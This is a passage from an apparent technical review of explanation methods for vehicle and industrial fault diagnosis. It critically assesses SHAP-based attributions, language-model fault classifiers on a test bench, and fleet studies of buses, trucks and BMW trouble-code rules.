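The group combined these scores into a single ranking but gave no rule for merging the 16 sets. Engine power ranked first, followed by the flow through the fuel system's pressure-control valve, the air-fuel ratio, the compressor outlet temperature, the fuel injected per cycle, vehicle speed, target acceleration, the intercooler outlet temperature, throttle position and air flow at the throttle. The group then retrained the location network on only these ten signals.

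| | 24 signals | 10 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.40% | 95.62% |
| Wrong windows per 1,000 | 26 | 44 |
| Training time | 22,999 seconds | 5,413 seconds |
| Time to process the test data | 5.01 seconds | 4.54 seconds |

The share of windows diagnosed wrongly rose from 2.60% to 4.38%, an increase of more than two-thirds, although the group calls the loss of accuracy slight. Training time fell from almost six and a half hours to about an hour and a half. Accepting more errors for faster training is reasonable if a team retrains often, but not if it trains once and then relies on the diagnoses for months.

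Dropping signals also probably did not produce the whole saving. Only the first layer of this network depends on the number of inputs, so if the rest of the design stayed the same, going from 24 signals to 10 removed just 1,344 parameters out of hundreds of thousands. The time to process the test data fell by only 9%, and the attribution times in the earlier table hardly changed. The group's training settings include early stopping, so the smaller network may have stopped after fewer passes through the data. Training each version several times and reporting the number of passes would settle the question.

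A comparison with ten randomly chosen signals would have been even more useful. Many of the 24 signals carry nearly the same information, so a random ten might also reach 95%, in which case the result could not be credited to the attributions. The same would be true if ten signals quickly chosen by an engine specialist reached 95%.

The class-by-class scores add to the doubt. DeepLIFT SHAP gave high scores to intake pressure for the healthy car, turbine flow for single faults, and fuel-rail leakage and the air-fuel ratio at the catalytic converter for pairs of faults. None of these four signals is among the ten that the group kept. The network lost less than two percentage points without them, presumably because other signals could take their place. So a high score does not mean that this network needs the signal. The group published only overall figures for the retrained version, so it is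 unclear whether the extra errors fell mostly on pairs of faults.

### What the ranking can say about location

The network never receives the three corrupted signals, so the ranking can only include other signals. The class label already tells an engineer which of the three sensors to check, and reading that engine power mattered most adds nothing to that.

She could still use the scores to check whether a diagnosis is plausible. A pedal diagnosis based on throttle position and air flow makes physical sense, but one based on fuel level, which is among the 24 inputs, would be a warning sign.

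The steering sensor is the hardest case to explain. The network recognised 88% of the steering-only windows, although none of its inputs measures steering, yaw or sideways acceleration. The inputs cover the engine, the fuel system, the car's speed, and its target speed and acceleration. The network may have detected the driver's response to the fault, since a driver whose car wanders will probably lift off the pedal, which changes the engine signals. Or it may have learned to recognise particular drives. Target acceleration ranks seventh, and if the planned route sets that target, a faulty sensor cannot change it. Such a signal would help the network tell which drive a window came from, and therefore which fault the group had injected that day.

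The ranking could have exposed this problem if the group had used it to check the network. Instead, the study presents the scores as an aid to root-cause analysis, but gives no example of an engineer using them to find the faulty sensor.

### A language model that writes the reason

The July study separates detection from classification. A denoising autoencoder, trained on healthy recordings with added noise, flags windows that it rebuilds badly. On the gasoline car, 94% of its alarms were correct and it caught 99% of the faulty windows. On the electric car, the figures were 99.7% and 96%. (A column headed "mean error" adds nothing to this. Each entry is one minus the F1-score, which combines the two figures.)

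A "frozen" language model, whose parameters are not adjusted for the task, then classifies the flagged windows. Its only information about the car comes from its general training and the prompt. Because a few thousand raw numbers would make a poor prompt, the software first compares each five-second window with the same five seconds of a healthy run. For every signal, it computes the average difference, the largest difference, the share of samples stuck at zero or at the limit, and a standardised deviation, which is the difference relative to the signal's normal variation.

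Abboush and colleagues then arrange these numbers by suspect. For each candidate fault, the prompt lists the deviation of that component's own signal as direct evidence and the deviations that the fault would cause elsewhere as support. Here is a simplified, invented version for a pedal fault in which the throttle signal has moved more than the pedal signal:

| Candidate fault | Direct evidence | Support evidence |
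|---|---|---|
| Accelerator pedal | pedal position, medium | throttle position, strong |
| Throttle | throttle position, strong | engine torque, medium |
| Brake pedal | brake position, weak | vehicle speed, medium |

The throttle deviation appears twice, as a symptom in the first row and as a possible cause in the second. To answer correctly, the model has to infer that a throttle fault would not change the pedal signal. The format makes this inference easier, as intended. But it also means that people decided beforehand which signal is direct evidence for which fault, so the language model is given the distinction between cause and effect and has to apply it.

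The language model returns its chosen class, a ranked list of alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, the fault location and a short explanation. It is not allowed to answer "healthy", so it must name a fault even when the autoencoder has raised a false alarm, and will presumably give an explanation too. The published classification results cover only windows that contain a fault, so they do not show what explanations for false alarms look like.

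### Results without and with examples

Abboush and colleagues tested five small language models with no labelled examples in the prompt, and the models did badly. The best, Gemma 2 9B, correctly identified 52.9% of the gasoline car's faults and 45.2% of the electric car's. Phi-3.5 Mini got 2.9% right on the gasoline car, far below random guessing, though its calibration error implies an average confidence of nearly 90%.

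Adding labelled examples helped a great deal. Gemma 2 9B rose to 66.7% on the gasoline car and 96.2% on the electric one. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 35.7% to 79.2% on the gasoline car and from 33.3% to 92.3% on the electric one. But the examples came from seconds 15 to 25 of the same faulty runs that supplied the test windows, which started at second 30. So the model had to recognise a fault it had been given, correctly labelled, from a few seconds earlier in the same drive. Abboush and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure transfer to new runs.

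They conclude that the prompting strategy matters more than the size of the model. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples, because the prompt that added them also added a distinction between direct and support evidence. The test windows seem to have changed too, since the reported accuracies without examples fit totals of 70 gasoline and 42 electric windows, while those with examples fit 48 and 26. The prompt with both changes clearly worked better, but the tables cannot show how much of the gain came from the examples.

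The study's argument about model size is that Gemma 2 9B with examples beat every larger model without them. The study reports a ceiling of 54.4% for models without examples, but its tables include neither that figure nor any results for larger models without examples. The study also allows a fairer comparison, between models that all had examples. On what looks like the same set of 48 gasoline windows, the smaller Qwen2.5 7B got 38 right and the best of the larger models got 35.

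Some of the text does not match the tables. According to the text, Gemma 2 9B reached 83.3% on the gasoline car, while the other small models gave the same answer every time. In the table, Gemma 2 9B scores 66.7%, Qwen2.5 7B scores higher, and none of the small models gives only one answer. The text also reports that the models that repeated one answer had an average recall across classes of exactly 0.500. A model gets that score when it always gives the same answer in a two-class test, so the passage probably describes the two-class city recordings. The abstract also counts eight models, but the tables list twelve.

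### Two, three or five possible answers

The seven larger models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, took the test in three driving scenarios. All had labelled examples.

| Scenario | Vehicle | Possible faults | Random guessing | Mistral Small 24B | Range of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-urban | gasoline | 5 | 20% | 70.8% | 68.8–72.9% |
| Highway | electric | 3 | 33% | 100% | 65.4–100% |
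| Urban | gasoline | 2 | 50% | 100% | 83.3–100% |

Abboush and colleagues suggest that the non-urban scenario was harder because driving there varies more. It also had the most classes to choose from. In the urban scenario the model only had to tell a pedal gain fault from engine-speed noise, and the figures quoted for the collapsed models imply that giving the same answer every time would have scored about 61%. A later study by the same researchers, *LLM Ensemble Fault Classification for Automotive HiL Validation* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026), weakens the driving explanation further. It reports the same fault classes and closely matching results, but labels the five-class recordings as highway driving.

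The scores are based on very few windows. The non-urban accuracies are consistent with a test set of 48 windows, so the best of the seven models got 35 right and the worst got 33. For Mistral, which got 34 right, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 82%. The true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring windows overlap and come from only a few runs. Abboush and colleagues say they report confidence intervals, but their tables contain none.

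Most errors in the five-class test were confusions among accelerator, brake, throttle and steering faults. The researchers designed the evidence format for these cases, since each of these faults disturbs speed, torque and acceleration. They say the format reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. They did not run the larger models without the format, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

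The comparison also lacks an ordinary classifier. The prompt already contains a direct-evidence score for every candidate, so a few lines of code could pick the highest-scoring one. A small decision tree could weigh direct and support evidence together. If either did as well as a 24-billion-parameter language model, the language model would contribute only the wording of the report.

### Confidence and speed

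An engineer wants diagnoses given with a confidence of 0.9 to be right nine times out of ten. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Abboush and colleagues chose Mistral Small 24B as their main model partly for its calibration.

On the city recordings, Mistral was right every time with a calibration error of 0.286, so its average confidence must have been about 71%. On the highway recordings it was also always right, with an average confidence of about 89%. On the five-class recordings it was right 71% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.153. A diagnosis given with 70% confidence was therefore almost certain to be right in the city test, but may have been considerably less reliable in the five-class test. Too little confidence is a safer mistake than too much, but an engineer who learns that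 the model is usually right at 70% will also trust it at that level on recordings where it isn't.

The larger models took between 2.7 and 6.6 seconds per window, and Mistral took 4.9. Since a new window begins every second, none of them could keep up with a running test. Mistral would need about two minutes to process the 26 windows in a 30-second stretch of fault data. The delay hardly matters for recordings analysed after the test, and Abboush and colleagues recommend the method for offline use.

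### The written reasons

The July study prints two of Mistral's explanations, both for correct diagnoses. The explanation for a battery fault in the electric car cites "strong direct evidence" from the battery voltage, with a standardised deviation of 4.684 and an average difference of 6.671, and lists current, temperature and charge level as supporting evidence. The explanation for a pedal fault cites strong direct evidence from the pedal position and medium changes in the support signals.

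These explanations are readable, and an engineer can use the numbers to find a signal to plot. But nearly everything in them was already in the prompt, including the numbers, the strength levels and the division into direct and support evidence. The model adds the choice of candidate. A template could produce almost the same sentence for any candidate by filling in that candidate's row of the evidence. Two correct examples cannot show whether the written reason reflects what made the model choose.

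Explanations of wrong diagnoses would have been more informative. Mistral got 14 windows wrong in the five-class test, and each of those answers should have come with an explanation too. An engineer needs to know whether these explanations differ from those for correct diagnoses, for instance by describing the direct evidence as weak. If they use phrases like "strong direct evidence" in the same confident tone, they could lead her to the wrong component.

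Abboush and colleagues also discuss a third explanation but do not print it. It concerns the city-driving pedal fault mentioned earlier, which showed up more strongly in the throttle signal. The model correctly attributed the fault to the pedal, and they present this as evidence that it can tell a cause from a symptom. However, the model could not have chosen the throttle, because the city scenario had only two possible answers, the pedal and the engine-speed sensor.

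### Three follow-ups in August

In August 2026 the group posted three further studies of language models on bench recordings. In the simplest, Ouarrad and colleagues had Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-4 14B vote, weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence. On the five-class recordings the three models together reached 75.0%, classifying one more window correctly than the best single model had in July. Average accuracy over the three scenarios was 91.7%, compared with 90.3% for Mistral alone. Using five models gave slightly worse results than using three. The researchers picked the three models by their results on the same scenarios, so even this small gain may be partly luck.

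Voting reduced the average calibration error from 0.182 to 0.058, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.102 to 0.153. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

In *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis*, Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026) give the language model more help. They mapped which signals belong to which component and how a fault in one component spreads to others. Before the model runs, the software uses this map and a library of earlier cases to rank the possible fault locations, and adds the ranking to the prompt. The model can then reorder the list and explain its choice.

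This study's test was stricter than July's because the researchers removed all of a recording's windows from the library and the examples before testing on it. Gemma 3 27B located the fault in 83.3% of 60 gasoline windows and 94.4% of 18 electric ones. Taking a vote across each recording's windows gave the right answer for all 13 recordings. This is encouraging, but with only 13 recordings, the true error rate could still be around one in five.

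The electric car had only one recording of each fault, so removing it left no earlier case of the same fault to learn from. The correct answers for that car must have come from the signals in the window and the map that the engineers wrote, which counts in favour of written engineering knowledge. Ouarrad and colleagues report that the case library alone ranked the right location first half the time, but they don't report how well the software's full ranking does without a language model.

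The faults were also large. All 13 were gain faults, and in the printed gasoline example, the engine-speed signal averaged 6,971 revolutions per minute above the healthy run. A simple upper limit on engine speed would probably have detected this fault. The printed reason for the diagnosis refers to the strong engine-speed evidence and the ranking supplied by the software. As in July, the printed explanations are for correct diagnoses.

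The study's use of timing is promising, since the signal that goes wrong first is more likely to be the source. But the analysis loses much of the timing information because it starts at 15 seconds, while the faults began at about 12. In the electric example, all five listed signals therefore became "abnormal" at exactly 15.00 seconds.

The third follow-up, *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026), does without the healthy reference run. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on summaries of six signals and tested them on 38 recordings with six fault classes. They split the data by recording before cutting it into windows. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each got 31 recordings right (81.6%), Qwen2.5 3B got 29, and Mistral 7B got 4 because it gave nearly every recording the same label.

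The six signals include throttle position and engine speed but not the pedal or the steering wheel. Both leading models recognised every case of throttle noise and five of the six engine-speed gain faults. They did worst on the two classes that involve the pedal, often confusing them with each other. This evidence is only suggestive because there are so few recordings, but it fits the suspicion about the March network that a fault is harder to identify when the faulty signal is missing from the input.

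The 81.6% is hard to rely on until it is clear whether the prompt included the source file's name. Abboush and colleagues write in one passage that the prompt includes an identifier for the source file, and in another that they left the file name out. According to Ouarrad and colleagues, the group's file names contain the location of the fault, so including them could have revealed the answer.

For scoring, the fine-tuned models had to return only the fault label, so the 81.6% does not measure the quality of written explanations. The conclusion nevertheless states that explanations "stayed plausible even when a label was wrong", because the models confused faults that are physically close. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for a test engineer, since a reason that sounds equally good for the right component and its neighbour cannot help her catch the mistake.

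## Where else have explanations been applied to faults in vehicles and other safety-critical machines?

The researchers on the Clausthal bench knew the true fault because they had injected it, but those who study vehicles on the road have to infer it from repair records, warranty claims or rules engineers wrote earlier, any of which can be wrong. The decisions also differ, as a bus operator wants to know which part to replace before it fails, while a carmaker wants to recognise a new defect across its fleet.

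### Exhaust sensors in city buses

Modern diesel buses measure nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the exhaust before and after a catalyst, and use the readings to control how much urea solution they inject. When a NOx sensor fails, a warning lamp comes on. Some regulators also require the engine to cut its power, which can end the journey.

In *Identifying NOx Sensor Failure for Predictive Maintenance of Diesel Engines*, McKinley, Somwanshi and colleagues (2020) tried to predict these failures in US transit buses under warranty. They work for the engine maker Cummins Inc., which is unrelated to the survey by Cummins and colleagues. They combined warranty claims, engine computer data that workshops saved during repairs, and weather records from the station nearest each repair. They used XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and explained its predictions with SHAP.

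On test data for the sensor upstream of the catalyst, the model classified 88% of engines correctly. A model that never predicted a failure would have scored 79%, because only 21% of the engines had a failed sensor. McKinley and colleagues report a recall (the share of failures caught) of 0.82, but their table of right and wrong predictions implies that the model caught 12 of every 21 failures, or 57%. The model looks more useful for ranking engines by risk. The 10% of engines with the highest predicted risk contained 46% of the failures, and the top 30% contained 87%, which would help a fleet manager who can inspect only some of the buses.

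The team showed the SHAP plots to people involved in the project to check that the model made sense. The plot showed a lower risk of sensor failure for older engines, which should have worried the team because the same study found that failures rise sharply after about 4,600 engine hours as sensors wear out. The cause may be how the team calculated age. They counted up to the failure for an engine with a failed sensor, but up to the latest date available for a healthy engine. Healthy engines would therefore tend to look older regardless of wear. A model that relied on this would do worse on buses still in service, because nobody yet knows when their sensors will fail.

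The labels are also uncertain, because a sensor counts as failed if someone made a warranty claim for it. The trade magazine Fleet Maintenance describes needless replacement of NOx sensors as a systemic problem that often leaves the real fault in place. It quotes a product support leader at Cummins Inc. who blames misdiagnosis and "swapnostics". If many of the replaced sensors still worked, the model partly learned to predict technicians' replacement habits, and the SHAP scores partly reflect those habits.

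### Air-pressure failures in trucks

The readable model for air-pressure systems mentioned earlier comes from Sabancı University in Turkey, which used data from the truck maker Ford Otosan. *An Explainable AI approach for detecting failures in air pressure systems* (Farea, Mumcuoğlu and Ünel, 2025) presents the model by itself. Mumcuoğlu's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Root-Cause Determination for Automotive Applications Using Deep Learning* (2025), compares it with other methods on the same 140 trucks.

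The part supplies clean, dry compressed air to the brakes and suspension. It failed and had to be replaced in thirty of the trucks, and their data cover the 30 days before the failure. The researchers split the driving into 20-minute windows and calculated ten quantities for each, including the compressor's duty cycle (the share of time it runs), how often it switches on or off, and the lowest pressure in two of the brake circuits.

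| Method | Failed trucks found, out of 30 | False alarms, out of 110 healthy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts scoring three indicators | 16 | 5 |
| Experts who also saw brake use | 19 | 5 |
| Autoencoder | 18 | 0 |
| Language-model agents, best of five runs | 18 | 4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 24 | 6 |

The autoencoder and the explainable boosting machine, the readable one of the two, each classify 128 trucks correctly. The readable model finds six more failures but raises six more false alarms, which is a good trade if a truck stranded on the road costs more than an inspection.

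The comparison is not entirely fair to either model. The readable model learned from examples of failures, while the autoencoder was trained only on healthy trucks. However, 80% of the healthy trucks in the autoencoder's test were also in its training data. Mumcuoğlu chose the alarm threshold that gave each method its best score, apparently on the same trucks used for testing, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

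Compressor switching had the most influence on the readable model, followed by brake use and duty cycle. Farea and colleagues report that the explanations agree closely with expert knowledge. In the thesis, the model's failure probability has a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' total score for each truck. But the researchers had used expert knowledge to choose the ten quantities, so some of the agreement came from that choice. The agreement also doesn't show what was wrong inside the air unit, because a leak, a worn part or a failed dryer could each make the compressor run more.

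Unlike the Clausthal studies, the thesis includes explanations of wrong diagnoses. The model flagged one healthy truck because its compressor switched often and its minimum pressures were low. Those are sensible reasons to suspect a fault, so a mechanic reading them would have had no grounds to reject the alarm without inspecting the truck. In one failure the model missed, the compressor and the pressures looked normal throughout. Mumcuoğlu suggests that the signals may not have captured the failure, or that the workshop may have replaced the unit as a precaution.

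The language-model agents write their reasons in full sentences. Three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each assess one indicator, and a fourth makes the decision. Their instructions include thresholds taken from the experts, such as a duty cycle above 0.5 for three or four days without heavier braking. Mumcuoğlu argues that the detailed explanations make up for the failures the agents miss. This is hard to accept, because when the agents miss a failure, their explanation gives readers well-written reasons to believe that a failing truck is healthy. The agents' F1-score also varied from 0.62 to 0.69 over five runs on the same data, compared with 0.80 for the readable model.

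### A hidden component in Scania trucks

The truck maker Scania has published records of 23,550 heavy trucks and one of their engine components, which it calls Component X. About 90% of the trucks had no repair during the study, so their records show only that the component lasted at least that long. Survival analysis methods, first developed for medical research, can use such incomplete lifetimes.

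*SHAP-Driven Explainability in Survival Analysis for Predictive Maintenance Applications* (Kargar-Sharif-Abad, Kharazian and colleagues, 2024) compared four survival models on how well they ranked trucks by time to repair. A random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, ranked them best. It predicts a curve of survival probability over time, but standard SHAP explains a single number. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate the forest's predictions as single numbers, and applied SHAP to that model. The resulting scores describe the forest only as far as the two models agree.

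Scania also replaced the names of the measurements with number codes, so an engineer can learn from the scores which coded measurements matter but can't judge whether that makes physical sense. Kargar-Sharif-Abad and colleagues write that the SHAP analysis confirms the importance of the features it identified. Since SHAP also picked those features, this isn't independent confirmation. The researchers are at Stockholm University, and their study doesn't show that Scania uses the method.

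### Writing rules for trouble codes at BMW

Trouble codes are easier to read than raw signals, but a carmaker has a great many of them. *Harnessing Event Sensory Data for Error Pattern Prediction in Vehicles* (2024), an earlier study by Math, Lienhart and Schön, covers 1.7 million sequences averaging 150 codes each. Each code combines the ECU's identity, an error number and a status byte.

Engineers recognise a known defect in such data by writing a rule called an error pattern. A rule might require that codes 1 and 2 are present, and that either code 3 is absent or code 4 is present. *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning System for Error Pattern Rule Automation in Vehicles* (Math, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents CAREP, a system built to write these rules automatically. Two of the four researchers work at BMW. Their data contain 29,100 different codes and 474 error patterns.

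CAREP starts with two small models trained on sequences of codes, the way a language model is trained on text. One predicts the next code, and the other predicts which error patterns a car has. For each code in a car's history, the software measures how much its arrival changes the prediction for a given pattern. It keeps the codes that matter in a large enough share of the cars with that pattern, and the required share is larger for rare patterns.

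The software then calculates whether each remaining code makes the pattern more or less likely:

$$C(Y,X)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[P(Y\mid X,Z)-P(Y\mid Z)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the pattern, $X$ is the code and $Z$ is the earlier codes. If the probability of the pattern rises from 0.10 to 0.40 on average when the code arrives, $C$ is 0.30. A negative value suggests that the rule should require the code to be absent. (The formula in a later workshop version, *Neuro-symbolic rule discovery* by Math, Lorenz and Lienhart (2026), has the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

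Another calculation compares how often two codes occur together with how often they would by chance. If each code occurs in half of the cars with a pattern, they would occur together by chance in a quarter of those cars. If they occur together in 45%, the rule probably requires both, and if they occur together in 2%, either one is probably enough. A large language model receives these figures, descriptions of the codes and ten example sequences. It proposes five rules, each with a written reason and a level of confidence.

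To test the system, Math and colleagues hid the rules for 20 known patterns at a time and had CAREP rediscover them. The table gives the results for the rule it ranked first. The results for a language model alone are from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four that the researchers tried. The middle column gives the results without the two calculations just described, but with the list of candidate codes.

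| Measure | Language model alone | CAREP without the two calculations | Full CAREP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed codes that belong in the rule | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Share of the rule's codes that it found | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Share of code combinations judged correctly | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Share of combinations that should trigger the rule and did | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Most of the improvement comes from the list of candidates, which means the language model doesn't have to search 29,100 codes. Math and colleagues argue that the model cannot combine the codes correctly without the extra calculations. The calculations made the rules trigger more often when they should, but hardly changed the overall share of correct judgements. Even the full system found fewer than half of the codes in the true rules, so an engineer would still have a lot to correct.

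The test is also easier than the real task. The system started with labels from the hidden rule showing which cars had each pattern. A new defect has no rule yet, so somebody would first have to work out which cars share it. The correct answer in the test is an engineer's rule, which may not identify the broken part.

The written reasons cite the calculated figures and similar known patterns. Math and colleagues scored the rules but not the reasons, and they report no test in which BMW's engineers used them.

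Error patterns can also describe battery faults. *Learning to Predict, Discover, and Reason in High-Dimensional Discrete Event Sequences* (Math, 2026), a dissertation that brings this line of work together, examines patterns in battery-electric cars separately. The Clausthal group's July study is a more direct example of a written explanation for a single battery diagnosis.

### Explanations built from written knowledge

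Some systems start from engineers' existing documents, so the explanation can refer to a requirement or a known connection between parts. *Model-based Fault Classification for Automotive Software* (2022) uses the specification of the protocol through which workshop and test equipment communicates with ECUs. The researchers turned 350 pages of text into a formal model with about 12,500 states. Their software compares recorded messages with this model to find where the recording breaks the specification, then removes the messages unrelated to the fault and leaves the rest as the explanation.

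An industrial partner supplied 1,000 recordings, in which its test environment had marked 100 faults. The software found 95 of them, plus 10 that the test environment had missed, and took 24 minutes to check the whole set. Where the recordings lacked information, the researchers allowed for several possible behaviours, and the software cannot find errors that depend on the missing events. The method also needs a precise specification, which exists for a communication protocol but not for a worn compressor.

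Workshops need help finding the cause of a fault after they have read the trouble codes. According to *autowerkstatt4null* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic system for car workshops, a technician may still spend hours or even days at this stage ruling out one cause after another with separate test equipment.

*Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) describes a system that could track such a search. The system stores engineers' knowledge about trouble codes in an ontology, a structured map of concepts and the links between them. Neural networks classify the measured signals, and the system links each classification to the known connection that led to it. A technician could follow these links to see why the system flags a component as possibly faulty.

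Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller tested a general design of this kind on randomly generated problems with known solutions (*A Domain-Agnostic Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Multimodal Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection*, 2025). Such problems can show whether the search reaches the right answer, but not whether the system helps a technician find the fault sooner.

### Aircraft, trains and industrial plants

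Aviation researchers often rely on simulation because real faults are rare and dangerous to create. KN, Perrusquia and colleagues, in *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models* (2025), simulated the hydraulics of aircraft landing gear. They generated 370 scenarios involving pump faults, oil leaks, overheating and combinations of these, and added noise to the sensor readings. One model fills in missing or corrupted readings and another classifies the fault. LIME and SHAP show which readings influenced the result.

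The researchers state that explained diagnoses lead to more confident decisions and make unforeseen component failures less likely, but a simulation cannot establish either claim. To show fewer failures, they would need to compare maintenance records from aircraft whose engineers used the system with those from aircraft whose engineers did not.

Two industrial examples in the survey by Cummins and colleagues use records from real equipment. Choi and colleagues looked for early signs of shutdowns in chemical processes, judged their models by how many unplanned shutdowns the models detected, and used SHAP to look for the root cause. Steurtewagen and colleagues predicted faults with XGBoost and compared the features SHAP ranked as important with written reports on those faults. This second approach would suit vehicles well because a truck workshop could record which part had failed, and researchers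 could count how often the explanation had pointed to it.

A 2023 position paper by Pashami and colleagues, also titled *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, includes metro trains and commercial vehicles among its four worked cases. It argues that most research on explanations aims to win users' trust or debug models, and neglects the different kinds of explanation that different users need.

### What the reviews counted

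Cummins and colleagues searched four databases in June 2023 and found 6,932 papers. Most were not about predictive maintenance, and removing those and the duplicates left 296. They kept 102 of these for the review. The papers they rejected included 34 that mentioned an explanation method without showing any of its output, and three that offered no interpretation.

A paper could pass this part of the screening by printing an explanation, even if researchers had not checked it against a known fault or tried it out on engineers. The figure of 102 therefore shows how often researchers produce explanations, but gives little indication of how many of them work. Anomaly detection was the most common task in these papers, and SHAP was by far the most common method.

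*Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of industrial work, likewise found that SHAP and feature-importance methods dominate. Researchers use LIME less, partly because of concerns about how well it handles large problems. The review's open questions include how to evaluate the quality of explanations and how to use them in real-time systems.

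### Prototypes and tools in service

Carmakers already use error patterns to monitor their fleets, according to Math and colleagues, but experts write most of the rules for these patterns by hand. CAREP is a prototype tested on stored data. The air-pressure models also ran on past recordings, although Ford Otosan's system for collecting data from its trucks is in service. McKinley and colleagues listed preparing their model for production as a next step.

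*Threshold Selection for Classification Models in Prognostics* describes a test closer to everyday use. It compared a NOx-sensor model's predictions over one month with what happened, and used the mistakes to adjust the alarm threshold. The paper reports that this reduced both false alarms and missed failures. This is useful evidence about predictions, but not about explanations. None of these studies shows that an explained diagnosis from a learned model has changed repairs in a working fleet or workshop.

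The table compares the main applications. "None reported" in the last column means that the researchers describe no experiment in which engineers, technicians or operators used the explanations.

| Study | Fault and data | Model and explanation | Result | Explanation checked against a known fault? | Tested with users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinley and colleagues | NOx sensors in US buses; warranty, engine and weather data | XGBoost with SHAP | 88% accuracy; about 57% of failures caught | No; project members judged whether it was plausible | None reported |
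| Mumcuoğlu | Air-pressure units in 140 trucks; driving data | Explainable boosting machine | 91.4% accuracy; 24 of 30 failures caught | No; compared with experts' scores | None reported |
| Kargar-Sharif-Abad and colleagues | Unnamed engine component in 23,550 Scania trucks | Random survival forest; SHAP on an imitation model | Best of four models at ranking trucks | No; measurement names hidden | None reported |
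| Math and colleagues | 474 error patterns; trouble codes from 300,000 test sequences | Code-sequence models and a language model; written reasons | 78% of proposed codes correct | Rules checked against engineers' rules; reasons not checked | None reported |
| *Model-based Fault Classification for Automotive Software* | Communication faults in 1,000 ECU recordings | Formal model of the specification; shortened message sequence | 95 of 100 marked faults found, plus 10 more | Fault locations checked against the marked faults | None reported |
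| KN and colleagues | Landing-gear hydraulics; 370 simulated scenarios | Fault classifier with LIME and SHAP | High accuracy, according to the researchers | Unclear, although the simulated faults are known | None reported |

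## Do explanations show what the model used and where the fault began?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depended on. An engineer also wants it to lead her to the component where the fault began. A faithful explanation may not do this, because a model can recognise a fault from its effects without using the faulty signal.

### A faithful explanation can name the wrong part

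Suppose the pedal signal $r$ controls the throttle signal $d$, with $d = 2r$, and a model uses $d$ alone as its fault score. In a healthy run, the pedal reads 10% and the throttle 20%. The table shows two faults that open the throttle to 30%, with this run as the reference input. All the numbers are invented.

| Fault | Pedal signal $r$ | Throttle signal $d$ | Fault score | Credit to $r$ | Credit to $d$ |
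|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensor reads too high | 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Throttle stuck too far open | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both attribute the whole rise of 10 to $d$, which is correct, since the model never reads $r$. But the explanation is the same for both faults, so a technician who follows it will replace a good throttle when the pedal sensor is broken. The raw signals would help her more, because $d = 2r$ fails only when the throttle is stuck.

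For the pedal fault, the version of the Shapley value that infers missing signals from the remaining ones would assign each signal a value of 5. The faulty sensor gets some credit, but only because this version credits a signal that the model ignores. A method that always named the pedal as the cause would do even better on pedal faults, without using the model.

Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ABIGX*, measured both properties on the same explanations. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers often test fault diagnosis, with 33 variables and 14 faults. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highest-ranked variables with healthy values and recorded how quickly the model's score fell. To measure how well an explanation located the root cause, they checked whether it ranked the known root-cause variables above the others. A random ranking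 would score 0.5 on this second measure. These are the results for a neural network that names the fault:

| Explanation method | Root-cause score (higher is better) | Model's score as top variables are removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.415 | 0.043 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.400 | 0.042 |
| Plain gradient | 0.573 | 0.133 |
| ABIGX | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.584 | 0.121 |

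Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are among the most faithful of the five methods compared, but they rank the root causes worse than chance. The plain gradient is the least faithful but finds the cause better than either. ABIGX, which Zhuo and colleagues propose, is a form of Integrated Gradients whose reference is the faulty sample, altered until the network's internal representation looks healthy. It is the most faithful method, but its root-cause score is only slightly better than chance. On an autoencoder that detects faults in the same plant, all five methods they tested scored below 0.5.

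The gap narrowed for a classifier of images of defective silicon wafers, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.814 for root cause and ABIGX scored 0.839. In those images, the defect is itself the pattern the network has to recognise, so there are no downstream effects to mistake for the cause.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The removal test in the table above is the most common check. In the pedal example, resetting $d$ to 20 brings the fault score back to normal and resetting $r$ has no effect, so the explanation passes the test even though it points to the wrong part.

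Removal can also produce impossible combinations of signals, as replacing missing values does for SHAP. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that such tests on real data depend on how researchers choose to alter the inputs. Some researchers avoid strange inputs by retraining the model without the top-ranked signals, but this does not show which signals the original model used. If they retrained the pedal model without $d$, it would learn to use $r$ and lose no accuracy. They might then conclude that $d$ had been unimportant, when it was the only signal the original model used.

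Another check is to replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If the heat map hardly changes, it reflects the shape of the recording rather than anything the network learned. This check takes little computation and can catch a bad method, but a method that passes may still be inaccurate.

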